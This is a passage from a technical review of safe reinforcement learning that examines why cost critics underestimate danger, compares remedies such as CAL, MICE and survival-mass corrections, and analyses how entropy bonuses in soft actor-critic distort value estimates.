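Li, Kooij and Spaan, a separate group, have since measured the bias on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, using ten random seeds. They found that the critics underestimated cost early in training, when costs also exceeded the limit in both training and test episodes. Their own method's bias then converged to zero, while the methods they compared it with became over-cautious or unstable.

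### Is minimization the cause?

Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both explain the bias with the inequality above, citing Thrun and Schwartz. The inequality is correct, but it applies only as far as the agent really selects actions for low cost, and a constrained agent selects for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Take three equally good actions whose reward and cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$. The cost estimate of the chosen action is then off by

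$$-0.85\,\frac{\lambda \sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2}}$$

on average. With both standard deviations at 3, this is zero at $\lambda = 0$, −0.25 at $\lambda = 0.1$, −1.8 at $\lambda = 1$ and −2.5 at $\lambda = 10$. When the constraint is slack, the multiplier falls towards zero and the pressure disappears. Wu and colleagues say as much, limiting their argument to multipliers above zero. If minimization were the main cause, a critic's underestimate should deepen as its multiplier rises, and plotting one against the other would be a direct test.

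The explanation fits on-policy methods less well. Their critics learn from costs the current policy incurred and take no minimum over actions. The policy update can still introduce selection by shifting the policy towards actions whose costs happened to look low in the last batch of data, but the next batch includes the actual costs of those actions.

In CPO, it is also unclear that a low critic would cause violations. As Gao and colleagues write it, CPO's constraint is

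$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[c + \gamma V_c(s') - V_c(s)\right] \le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's cost, which implementations usually measure from recent episodes, and $V_c$ is the critic's estimate for a state. If the critic is too low by $u$ in every state, the bracket rises by $(1-\gamma)u$ and the left-hand side rises by $u$. A uniform underestimate would make CPO *more* cautious. (Implementations that subtract the average of the bracket remove even this effect.) For the critic to cause violations, it has to be especially wrong about the states that dangerous actions lead to.

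Cost critics can also underestimate danger for reasons other than minimization. For example, networks usually start with outputs near zero, the lowest value a cost can have. If an agent incurs the same cost at every step and its critic starts at zero, after $n$ full rounds of one-step updates the estimate is still too low by a fraction $\gamma^n$ of the true value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 37% after 100 rounds and 5% after 300.

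The critic may also lag behind the policy. As a robot learns to run faster, its true cost rises, and a critic fitted to its earlier, slower behavior will underestimate that cost. Once the robot starts to slow down, the same lag causes an overestimate. The sign of the bias from lag should therefore depend on whether cost is rising or falling, whereas minimization should cause an underestimate whenever the multiplier is positive.

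Learning is even slower when costs are rare. Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute the early underestimates in their navigation tasks to the sparse cost signal, which they call the main bottleneck in such tasks, ahead of how the agent explores. Wu and colleagues also mention sparse costs in a footnote about a task where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles. Early in training on that task, even their deliberately raised cost estimate did not exceed the true cost.

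An appendix experiment counts against simple undertraining as the explanation. It raised the number of updates per step of experience, up to 20, for several rival off-policy methods. Rewards improved, but the methods stayed within their cost limits no better than before. If the critics had only needed more passes over the data, the extra updates should have helped. The critics could still have lagged behind the policies, which were also updated more often, or had too few accidents to learn from, since extra updates add no new accidents to the data.

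Minimization probably contributes in off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian, which combine noisy critics with a large multiplier. For the on-policy results, a slow start and a lagging critic seem at least as plausible. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Averaging several critics can reduce independent noise, but if none was trained on an accident, they will all be wrong in the same direction. For that case, Li, Kooij and Spaan suggest changing what the critic learns from, for example by replaying informative transitions more often.

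### A penalty against overestimated risk

*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) addresses overestimation of cost by the critic, rather than underestimation. Such errors can last because an agent avoids actions whose cost it overestimates.

Their method adds the violations so far in an episode to the critic's forecast of future violations, and compares the total with a limit of 25. It then multiplies the reward by a weight that stays close to 1 until the total nears the limit, reaches 0 at the limit and is about −2 one violation beyond it. To keep the forecast from running high, they cap it at the limit and train the critic with an extra L2 penalty, which charges it for the square of its own output. For a training target $y$, the critic minimizes

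$$(Q_c - y)^2 + \mu Q_c^2, \qquad \mu = 0.1.$$

The minimum is at $Q_c = y/(1+\mu)$. Since costs are never negative, shrinking the estimate towards zero always moves it in the optimistic direction, here by 9%. This looks harmless, but the target contains another estimate that the penalty has already shrunk, so the reductions compound. With their discount factor of 0.99, the critic behaves as if the discount factor were $0.99/1.1 = 0.9$. For a constant cost $c$ per step, the correct value is

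$$\frac{c}{1-0.99} = 100c, \qquad \text{while the penalized value is} \qquad \frac{c}{1.1-0.99} \approx 9.1c.$$

The critic would then understate future cost by 91%. This assumes a network flexible enough to minimize the penalized error in every state, and a real network may not reach that minimum.

In Zhang and Guo's experiments, costs nevertheless ended close to the limit, while CPO and an agent trained without constraints went well over it. The running count of violations may explain this. For an agent that spreads its allowance of 25 violations evenly over 1,000 steps, the correct forecast at any moment is about 2.5, while the penalized critic's forecast would be about 0.23. Either forecast adds very little to the total, and the exact count keeps the agent near the limit. A filter that relied on the critic alone would lack this protection.

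When the agent was also trained without the penalty on two tasks, rewards rose more slowly but eventually reached a similar level, and in the harder task both reward and cost varied more between runs. The penalty evidently made learning steadier. The experiment measured reward and cost but not the critic's error, so it doesn't show that the critic had been overestimating anything. Old data from a reckless phase of training is a common source of overestimated risk, but little of it remained here because the method clears its stored experience at the start of every epoch.

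Zhang and Guo also start training with twice the intended cost limit and lower it to 25 over the first 50 epochs, or 1.5 million steps, partly because a critic that is inaccurate early in training might overestimate cost and penalize the agent too much. But the measurements of early underestimation show critics making the opposite error. If that happens here, the limit is relaxed when the critic is already too lenient.

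### CAL: a margin for disagreement

Wu and colleagues correct the bias by training several cost critics and acting on a value above their average. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the cost estimate with

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}_i\big(\hat Q_c^i\big) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\big(\hat Q_c^i\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the critics and $k$ sets the degree of caution. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. With two critics and $k = 1$, the formula gives exactly the higher of the two estimates, and with $k = -1$ it gives the lower.

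CAL uses four critics for its running tasks and six for navigation, usually with $k = 0.5$. In the three-action example, averaging four critics with independent errors raises the lowest estimate from 7.5 to 8.7. Adding half a standard deviation raises it to about 9.9, close to the true cost of 10. If the critics share half of their error variance, the result is about 8.8, still above the limit of 8. If they share all of it, their estimates are identical and the result stays at 7.5. CAL's critics learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights, so they probably share some of their error variance.

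A permanent margin would cost reward, because it rules out some policies that are in fact safe. CAL therefore also changes the penalty. In place of $\lambda$, it weights the cost by

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \rho\left(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}\big] - d\right)\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant, usually 10. The weight rises at once when the estimate exceeds the limit and drops at once when it falls below, without waiting for the slow-moving multiplier. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so it collects more data about the same region and the critics come to agree there. In their tests, the critics' disagreement shrank during training, and the raised estimate came down towards the true cost.

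The upper bound seems to reduce violations. With $k = 0$, they increased significantly, and on two navigation tasks the agent never settled within its limit. A larger $k$ generally lowered cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. The number of critics mattered less, except on a harder task.

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where the policy bid for 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. CAL still violated it at rates of 18.2% in the third week and 17.3% in the fourth, though four other methods had higher rates, from 19.5% to 23.1%. CAL also brought in several times as much in payments as the other methods in the third week and more than twice as much in the fourth.

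Li, Kooij and Spaan provide an outside comparison in simulated traffic, with one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes:

| Scenario | Test collisions, SAC-Lagrangian | Test collisions, CAL | Unsafe events in training, SAC-Lagrangian | Unsafe events in training, CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 1,755 | 739 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 1,965 | 1,675 |
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 1,570 | 1,544 |

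CAL differs from SAC-Lagrangian in its penalty as well as its critics, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the upper bound. The gain nearly vanishes in overtaking, where the simulator lets other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. A more cautious forecast helps little when the present state contains no sign of the danger.

The same upper bound appears in work on agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data to check their estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses it to decide whether a policy exceeds its cost limit, even though this permits fewer policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains the critic to assign unsafe and unfamiliar actions a cost above a chosen value.

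### MICE: charging for remembered danger

Critics that have all seen too few accidents may agree on a low cost, and then CAL adds almost no margin. Gao and colleagues use a memory of past accidents instead. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra, artificial cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in N_k(s)} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}.$$

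Here $N_k(s)$ is the set of the ten nearest stored states, $\ell_i$ is the distance to each of them in a compressed description of the state, and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten are identical to the present state, the sum is 10 and the extra cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. (The method then rescales these figures.)

The formula comes from research on exploration, where a similar sum estimates how often an agent has visited places like its current one, and the agent gets a bonus when the count is low. MICE counts only visits to dangerous places and gives the agent a larger penalty as the count rises.

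The critic's training target becomes

$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right],$$

and the weight $\beta$ adjusts itself according to the critic's measured error:

$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\left\{\gamma^n\left(\beta_n - \frac{\eta\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\right),\, 0\right\}.$$

The error $\epsilon_n$ is the current estimate minus the discounted cost of episodes sampled from the current policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. When the critic's estimate is too low, $\epsilon_n$ is negative and $\beta$ tends to rise; when it is too high, $\beta$ falls.

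The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the correction fade, which the proof of convergence requires. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is below 0.01 by the 500th update, so almost none of the extra cost remains. This suits a bias that is worst at the start, like the one Li, Kooij and Spaan observed, but would not suit one that persists as long as the multiplier is positive.

With six seeds per method and a limit of 25, MICE greatly reduced violations, and its critic's bias approached zero. In the most informative comparison, a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the remembered cost. Performance dropped, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did, so raising every estimate did not make the agent reliably safer. This agrees with the CPO calculation above, in which a uniform error could not cause violations, and suggests that the harm comes from critics underestimating cost in particular places.

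Gao and colleagues also tried taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates, using PID-Lagrangian on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it, and MICE kept to the cost limit better. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks. Lag would leave a similar bias, because if both critics are behind the policy, both estimates will be too low.

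MICE comes with a guarantee about the worst case after each update. The new policy's cost is at most

$$d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $I$ is the expected total of the added cost, $\varphi$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The term $-I$ makes this tighter than CPO's bound. But with the settings in the experiments ($\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$), the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would add 140 to a limit of 25, so the evidence for MICE is its measured results rather than this bound.

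Because MICE relies on a memory of accidents, the agent also has to incur a cost before MICE can flag similar states as dangerous. For settings such as driving, Gao and colleagues propose filling the memory from existing records instead.

### Futures that failure removes

An agent can also underrate danger without a cost critic. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) identifies such an error in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains agents to reach goals without a designed reward. For each action, the method randomly picks a later state from the same episode, favoring states soon after the action, and treats it as a goal the action led to. The critic learns to distinguish these goals from goals taken from other episodes, so its score indicates how likely the action is to bring the agent to a given goal.

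When a fall or collision ends the episode, the standard method can pick only from the states before the failure, and it treats them as the whole future. An action followed by ten good steps and a fall can then get the same score as one followed by hundreds of good steps.

The missing quantity is what Li, Duan and colleagues call the survival mass, the probability that the agent is still going at the randomly chosen later moment. For an episode that lasts $L$ more steps before failing, it is

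$$\hat Z = 1 - \gamma^L.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the survival mass $\hat Z$ is 0.10 for ten steps, 0.63 for a hundred and 0.99 for five hundred. Restricting the choice to surviving states is equivalent to dividing the value of reaching a goal by $\hat Z$, which inflates that value by a factor of about 10.5 in the ten-step episode and by less than 1% in the five-hundred-step one. Since $\hat Z$ is never more than 1, the error always makes the action look better than it is, and it is largest just before a failure. The error does not depend on noise or on taking a maximum, so more critics or more data would not remove it.

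Safe-CRL weights each training example by $\hat Z$, so that short episodes that end in failure count for less in the critic. It also trains a small network to predict each action's survival mass, $Z(s,a)$, and adds $\log Z(s,a)$ to the score the policy maximizes. The only safety information it uses is whether an episode ended in failure.

They compared it with the standard method on twelve simulated tasks, and average survival time rose in all of them. The tasks with walking robots had slippery ground. A four-legged robot walking to a goal survived 911 of 1,000 steps, compared with 422 with the standard method, and spent 684 steps at the goal instead of 277. A humanoid robot crossing a course with pits survived 647 steps instead of 112. Almost all of the gain came from the $\log Z$ term. In a smaller test with a humanoid, that term alone raised survival from 114 steps to 397, while reweighting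 the critic's examples without that term raised it only to 146.

In five of the twelve tasks, however, Safe-CRL reached the goal at least once in a smaller share of episodes than the standard agent did. For the four-legged robot, that share fell from 87% to 81% on open ground and from 62% to 52% in a large maze. An episode counts as a success even if the robot falls over after reaching the goal, as the standard agent often did.

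The correction can itself be too optimistic. When an episode reaches its time limit without a failure, Li, Duan and colleagues count every later moment as survived, so the network may overestimate survival for states near the end. The method also covers only failures that end an episode. If a robot scrapes a wall and continues, its survival mass stays the same because it loses no future states.

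## Entropy regularization: what a reward for randomness does to value estimates

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the method that SAC-Lagrangian extends, gives the agent a bonus at every step for choosing its actions at random. The bonus encourages the agent to keep trying alternatives rather than rely on a single way of doing the task. The critic's soft values include both the task reward and these bonuses. The bonuses raise the values most in states where the choice of action hardly matters, including those where every action leads to failure.

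### The soft value

The usual measure of a policy's randomness is its entropy,

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and $\log|A|$ if it chooses evenly among $|A|$ actions. Logarithms here are natural, so an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of $r + \alpha H$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward and the temperature $\alpha$ is the extra reward per unit of entropy.

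In a single state with known Q-values, the agent needs the probabilities that maximize $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$. Ma (2023), in *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges*, solves this with a multiplier $\kappa$ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \alpha\log\pi(a) - \alpha - \kappa = 0,$$

so $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the soft value:

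$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

At the delivery robot's junction, the detour is worth 4 and the shortcut 3.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot takes the detour on 69% of trips and the shortcut on 31%. Its average reward is 3.75 and its entropy bonus is 0.62, so the soft value is 4.37, which is more than either route is worth.

Over a long task the bonuses add up. The best policy without randomness earns $V^*$ and no bonus, so the soft value cannot be lower than $V^*$. No policy earns more than $V^*$ in reward or more than $\alpha\log|A|$ per step in bonuses. Together these give

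$$V^* \le V_{\text{soft}} \le V^* + \frac{\alpha\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With four actions, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the soft value can exceed the true value by up to 27.7. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the true value is at most 100. The inflation reaches its limit when all actions are equally good in every state, but then it does no harm because it is the same everywhere.

The policy itself may lose very little reward. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. Older bounds guaranteed only that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature. At the junction, the robot loses 0.25 per trip at $\alpha = 1$, 0.014 at 0.2 and 0.0003 at 0.1. The result does not cover the inflation of the policy's critic. When two actions tie, the agent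 loses nothing by choosing at random, but the soft value is still too high by $\alpha\log 2$ for every such choice.

With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral and the entropy can be negative. A policy spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which is 0.69 for the whole range from −1 to 1 but −1.61 for an interval of width 0.2. The lower bound then no longer holds, and a task that requires precise actions can have a soft value below $V^*$.

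Entropy also depends on the units of the action. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) argue in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that the best policy should not change when a robot's acceleration is expressed in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared. This conversion makes every interval about 11,800 times wider, which raises the entropy of the same behaviour by 9.4 nats.

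### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Some methods charge the agent for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$ instead of paying it for randomness. Developers often use such a penalty when they fine-tune language models. The charge is $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the resulting value:

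$$V_{\text{KL}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The sum has become a weighted mean, so this value can never exceed the highest Q-value. If the reference policy chooses evenly, the robot's junction is worth 3.68, less than the 4 it could earn by always taking the detour. (Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft Q(λ)*, give this formula and then state that it lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\log n$ for $n$ values. That is true of the sum, at a temperature of 1, but not of the mean.)

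When the reference policy is uniform, the KL divergence is $\log|A| - H$. The penalty and the bonus then differ by the same $\alpha\log|A|$ at every step and produce the same behaviour, but the critics learn different values. In the example with four actions, one critic's values are 27.7 higher than the other's.

This equivalence fails if some states offer more actions than others. Mohammadpour and colleagues consider a state with two equally rewarding actions. One ends the episode, and the other leads to a second state with $n$ actions, all of which end the episode with no further reward. The second state is worth $\alpha\log n$ in entropy alone, so the agent takes the direct route with probability only $1/(n+1)$. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference, it would take each route half the time.

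Suppose the robot's wet corridor opens onto ten equally good doors and the dry one onto a single door. At $\alpha = 1$ and without discounting, the entropy bonus adds 2.3 to the value of the wet corridor. Each percentage point of fall risk lowers the value of a crossing by 0.6, so the extra doors would offset nearly four additional falls per hundred crossings.

Many poor options can outweigh one good option. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a planner moves along a chain of ten states. Leaving at once earns a reward of 0.9, each later exit earns 0.1 less than the one before, and reaching the far end earns 0.5. The planner should therefore leave at once. But at $\alpha = 1$, the ten ways to continue give continuing a soft value of 2.74, compared with 0.9 for leaving.

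The order is right only below a temperature of about 0.14. Painter and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature always gives the right recommendation, but their guarantee would require a temperature of about 0.005 here. In a version of the chain where the far end has a reward of 1 and is the best choice, low temperatures also made the planner explore too little to find it. The paper's solution is to search at random but store plain values and base the final recommendation on those. This converges to the best action at any temperature.

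### A doomed state that looks better than a recoverable one

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) constructs a problem where rewarding entropy masks how bad one state is. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a recoverable state and a positive one to a doomed state. In the recoverable state, the agent picks again, earning 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for anything else. In the doomed state, every number earns −1.

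An agent with exact control should choose the recoverable state and earn 1. But with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the soft values are

$$V_{\text{doomed}} = \log\left(2e^{-1}\right) = -1 + \log 2 = -0.31,$$

$$V_{\text{recoverable}} = \log\left(0.2e^{1} + 1.8e^{-20}\right) \approx 1 + \log 0.2 = -0.61.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the same figures are −0.304 and −0.603, according to the paper's appendix. The doomed state earns the full entropy bonus of 0.69 because acting at random cannot make the outcome worse there. The recoverable state loses 1.61 because the agent has to keep its actions within a band of width 0.2.

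The two states differ by 2 in reward and by $\alpha\log 10$ in entropy bonus, so their order flips at $\alpha = 2/\log 10 \approx 0.87$. The last column of the table shows how often the best policy for the soft objective chooses the recoverable state.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | Doomed state | Recoverable state | Chooses recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.61 | 42% |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 50% |
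| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.2 | −0.86 | 0.68 | 99.95% |

SAC did worse than the 42% in the first row. Its policy is a bell curve, and the peak settled in the middle of the doomed half, so almost every episode ended in the doomed state. The curve also has to be very narrow in the recoverable state to keep its tails away from the −20. For the policies SAC learned, the appendix gives values of −1.70 for the recoverable state and −0.49 for the doomed state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, chose correctly.

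Entropy regularization lowers the value of a state that requires precise action by an amount that depends on the width of the safe band and the temperature, and hardly at all on the consequences of a miss. If the penalty for a miss were 2,000 instead of 20, the recoverable state's soft value would still be −0.61.

A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy would lower both values by 0.69 and leave them in the wrong order. A reference policy that put half its probability on the safe band would correct the order, making the recoverable state worth 0.31 and the doomed state −1.

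The paper also proves a general version. One can insert new states between a state and its successors. In these new states, some actions continue as before and the rest end the episode. Adjusting the share of each and the final reward can make the entropy-regularized agent behave in any way in the original state, without changing which policy is best for reward. Doing this everywhere can turn the entropy-regularized optimum into the worst policy of the original task. The proof shows how bad the distortion can get, but it gives little evidence of how often such distortion occurs in practice, because the inserted rewards are free choices.

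The evidence that they occur comes from simulated control tasks. SAC earned less reward than PPO when steering a vehicle along a path at speed, flying a quadrotor by setting each rotor's speed, and making a small quadruped robot walk. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on SAC's own data but without the entropy term. At one point when the vehicle was about to leave the path, the action with the highest soft value, which includes the entropy term, took it further off. The second critic gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO had learned one of these. For the quadrotor, the action with the highest soft value produced too little thrust to hold it up, while the second critic again rated a better action highest.

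These experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$, a temperature that gives the correct answer in the small problem. But precise control reduces the entropy bonus, and the reductions add up over motors and time steps. If a quadrotor must keep each of its four rotors within a tenth of the rotor's range, its entropy bonus is 1.8 lower per step than in a state where any action works.

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. A more direct test used a modified SAC that switched to the plain values wherever its two critics disagreed strongly. This change largely corrected SAC's behaviour on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, but it would be hard to use in larger problems because it requires comparing the critics across the whole range of actions. Automatic temperature tuning helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO.

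The same distortion helped SAC beat PPO on three other tasks, including one where a wall stood between the agent and its goal. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where the reward for getting closer was highest, while the soft values led SAC around it.

### Bonuses that stop when the episode ends

An agent receives entropy bonuses only while an episode lasts. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates the effect of this in SimpleChain, a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, which finishes the episode. Actions between −1 and 0.8 move it left, and those from 0.8 to 1 move it right.

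A fully random policy has an entropy of 0.69, which adds 0.14 to the reward per step at $\alpha = 0.2$. After the step penalty, the agent still gains 0.09 per step by not finishing. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, staying forever has a soft value of about 9 but a true return of −5, while finishing has a true return of at least −0.2. SAC made almost no progress with a fixed temperature. It eventually solved the task with automatic tuning, but only after the temperature had fallen far enough.

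Mohammadpour and colleagues saw the same effect in grids with increasing numbers of dimensions. The agent received a penalty of 1 per step until it reached the far corner, and the temperature $\alpha$ was 0.4. With more than six dimensions, the agent took extremely long to finish. In seven dimensions it has 14 possible moves, so the entropy bonus can reach $0.4\log 14 = 1.06$ per step, slightly more than the penalty. They fix this by dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions, which caps the bonus at $\alpha$ in every state.

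If the entropy is negative, the agent has a reason to end the episode early, as it does under a KL penalty. The effect on safety depends on how the episode ends.

| Entropy term per step | Episode ends in success | Episode ends in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The agent puts off finishing | The accident looks worse than it is |
| Negative, or a KL penalty | The agent hurries to finish | The accident looks better than it is |

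The bottom right-hand case is the dangerous one, and SAC's usual settings can produce it. The automatic tuning typically targets an entropy of −1 per motor. For a robot with six motors and a temperature of $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives a penalty of 1.2 per step, or up to 120 over a long task with $\gamma = 0.99$. A fall that ends the episode lets the robot avoid this penalty. The tuning usually lowers the temperature during training, which shrinks the penalty.

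Yu and colleagues found a case of the opposite kind in a simulated two-legged walker. The robot could earn 300 points for reaching a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, it began doing the splits and staying there until the time limit, which avoided a fall and let it keep collecting entropy bonuses. The bonuses had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the robot was still recovering from this behavior.

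SACLite and SACZero are two proposed remedies. SACLite leaves the entropy term out of the critic's target and keeps it only in the policy update, so the policy stays random but the critic predicts task reward alone. SACZero keeps the term in the target but subtracts its running average, so the bonus averages zero. Both solved SimpleChain at the fixed temperature where SAC failed, and both soon stopped doing the splits. On a harder walking course with pits and stairs, SACLite did better than SACZero.

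In a version of SimpleChain that never ended, all three methods did equally well. But SACLite also clearly beat SAC on two robot-arm tasks without a natural end and on three of eight tasks from another benchmark, so termination doesn't fully explain the difference. The authors suggest two further causes, that the size of the bonus keeps changing during training and that the bonus obscures the task reward. On four standard running and hopping tasks, SAC and SACLite performed almost equally well.

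SACLite, which leaves the entropy term out of the critic, would also get the doomed-state problem right. At $\alpha = 1$, a policy whose action distribution can have any shape almost never misses the safe band, so SACLite's critic would value the recoverable state at almost exactly 1 and the doomed state at −1.

### The case for entropy

Favouring states that tolerate random actions is often sensible. Suppose nine tenths of a robot's possible actions keep it on a broad path and one tenth keep it on a ledge. The entropy term makes the broad path worth $\alpha\log 9$ more, or 0.44 at $\alpha = 0.2$. If the robot's motors slip or its map is out of date, the ledge really is more dangerous, and a critic trained in a perfect simulator would miss that. The entropy term overvalues the doomed state because it rewards freedom of choice even when every choice is bad.

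*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) makes this argument precise. It considers an adversary who sees the policy and then lowers the rewards within a fixed budget. The adversary does the most damage by targeting the actions the policy takes most often, so a policy that spreads its choices over more actions loses less. For a suitable budget, any policy's worst-case reward equals its reward plus its entropy, so maximizing reward plus entropy also maximizes worst-case reward.

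Their second theorem covers changes in how the world responds to the agent, and it needs more conditions. Rewards must be positive, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + H(s'|s,a),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and the second term is the entropy of the next state. An agent trained this way has a guaranteed minimum performance under a range of altered conditions, and the range widens as the policy becomes more random. The guarantee does not apply to the reward on which the agent trained. The second term is also odd as a safety measure, since it pays the agent for unpredictable outcomes. The wet floor, with its one-in-ten chance of a fall, would earn 0.33 more from this term than the predictable detour. If outcomes are equally random everywhere, the term is a constant and makes no difference.

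The experiments support the general idea. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The agent trained with standard reinforcement learning always used the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularized agent used many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, only the entropy-regularized one coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When the researchers pushed the puck aside during an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger disturbances. So the entropy coefficients that make an agent robust also distort its values most.

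Entropy regularization also did better than adding random noise to an ordinary agent's actions. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the regularized agent moved precisely past those regions and acted more randomly later, where it had room. When Eysenbach and Levine blocked part of the open area, the regularized agent often found a way round. The noisy agent could also get round, but it strayed into the costly regions.

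However, a policy can be random even if its critic doesn't count entropy. Yu and colleagues built a similar navigation task and added an obstacle after training. Over 500 episodes, SACLite averaged a return of 9.68 and SAC 9.46. The best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. SACLite also held up well against adversarial changes in reward. Yu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that designers can get much of the robustness without the inflated values.

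### Cost critics and the randomness of the policy

Cost critics normally have no entropy term, so the inflation described above does not affect them directly. But they predict the cost of a policy that acts partly at random. If the designers later deploy a less random version, such as one that always takes the policy's average action, the cost estimates no longer match the agent's behaviour.

Cliff walking, an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, shows the effect. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge. Each step gives a reward of -1, and a fall gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. One time in ten, the agent picks its move at random. Q-learning updates its estimates towards the value of the best next action and learns the shortest route, which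 runs along the cliff. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including the random ones. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training because it falls less often.

The shortest route takes 13 steps, and the agent starts 11 of them next to the cliff. Each of these 11 steps carries a 2.5% chance of a random move over the edge, so the agent falls on about one attempt in four. A cost critic trained on this agent's experience would correctly predict this rate. But once the designers turn off the random moves, the same route carries no risk of a fall, and the critic's estimate is far too high.

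This error makes an agent overcautious, but the opposite error is also possible. The delivery robot's best policy within its cost limit took the shortcut on half its trips. If the designers made the robot always take the shortcut, it would incur twice the permitted cost. Removing randomness lowers the risk only if the remaining action is safer than the ones it replaces.

Entropy can also make a cost limit harder to meet even when cost estimates aren't used to set the penalty. Yu and colleagues tested SAC, SACLite and SACZero on six navigation tasks that allowed one violation per 2,000 steps, setting the Lagrange multiplier from the measured violation rate rather than from a critic. SACLite and SACZero met the limit by the end of training on all six tasks, but after 5 million steps SAC still exceeded it on the two that involved pushing a box. They attribute this to the changing entropy bonus,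 which makes the values still harder to learn when the multiplier already keeps changing the balance between reward and cost.

### Why control as inference can seek out risk

A related approach, described in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), treats choosing actions as statistical inference. In its simplest form, it severely underestimates danger. The designer adds an imaginary event to each time step, "this step was optimal", with probability $e^{r}$ for a reward of $r$. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which the designer can ensure by subtracting a constant from all of them. The designer then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

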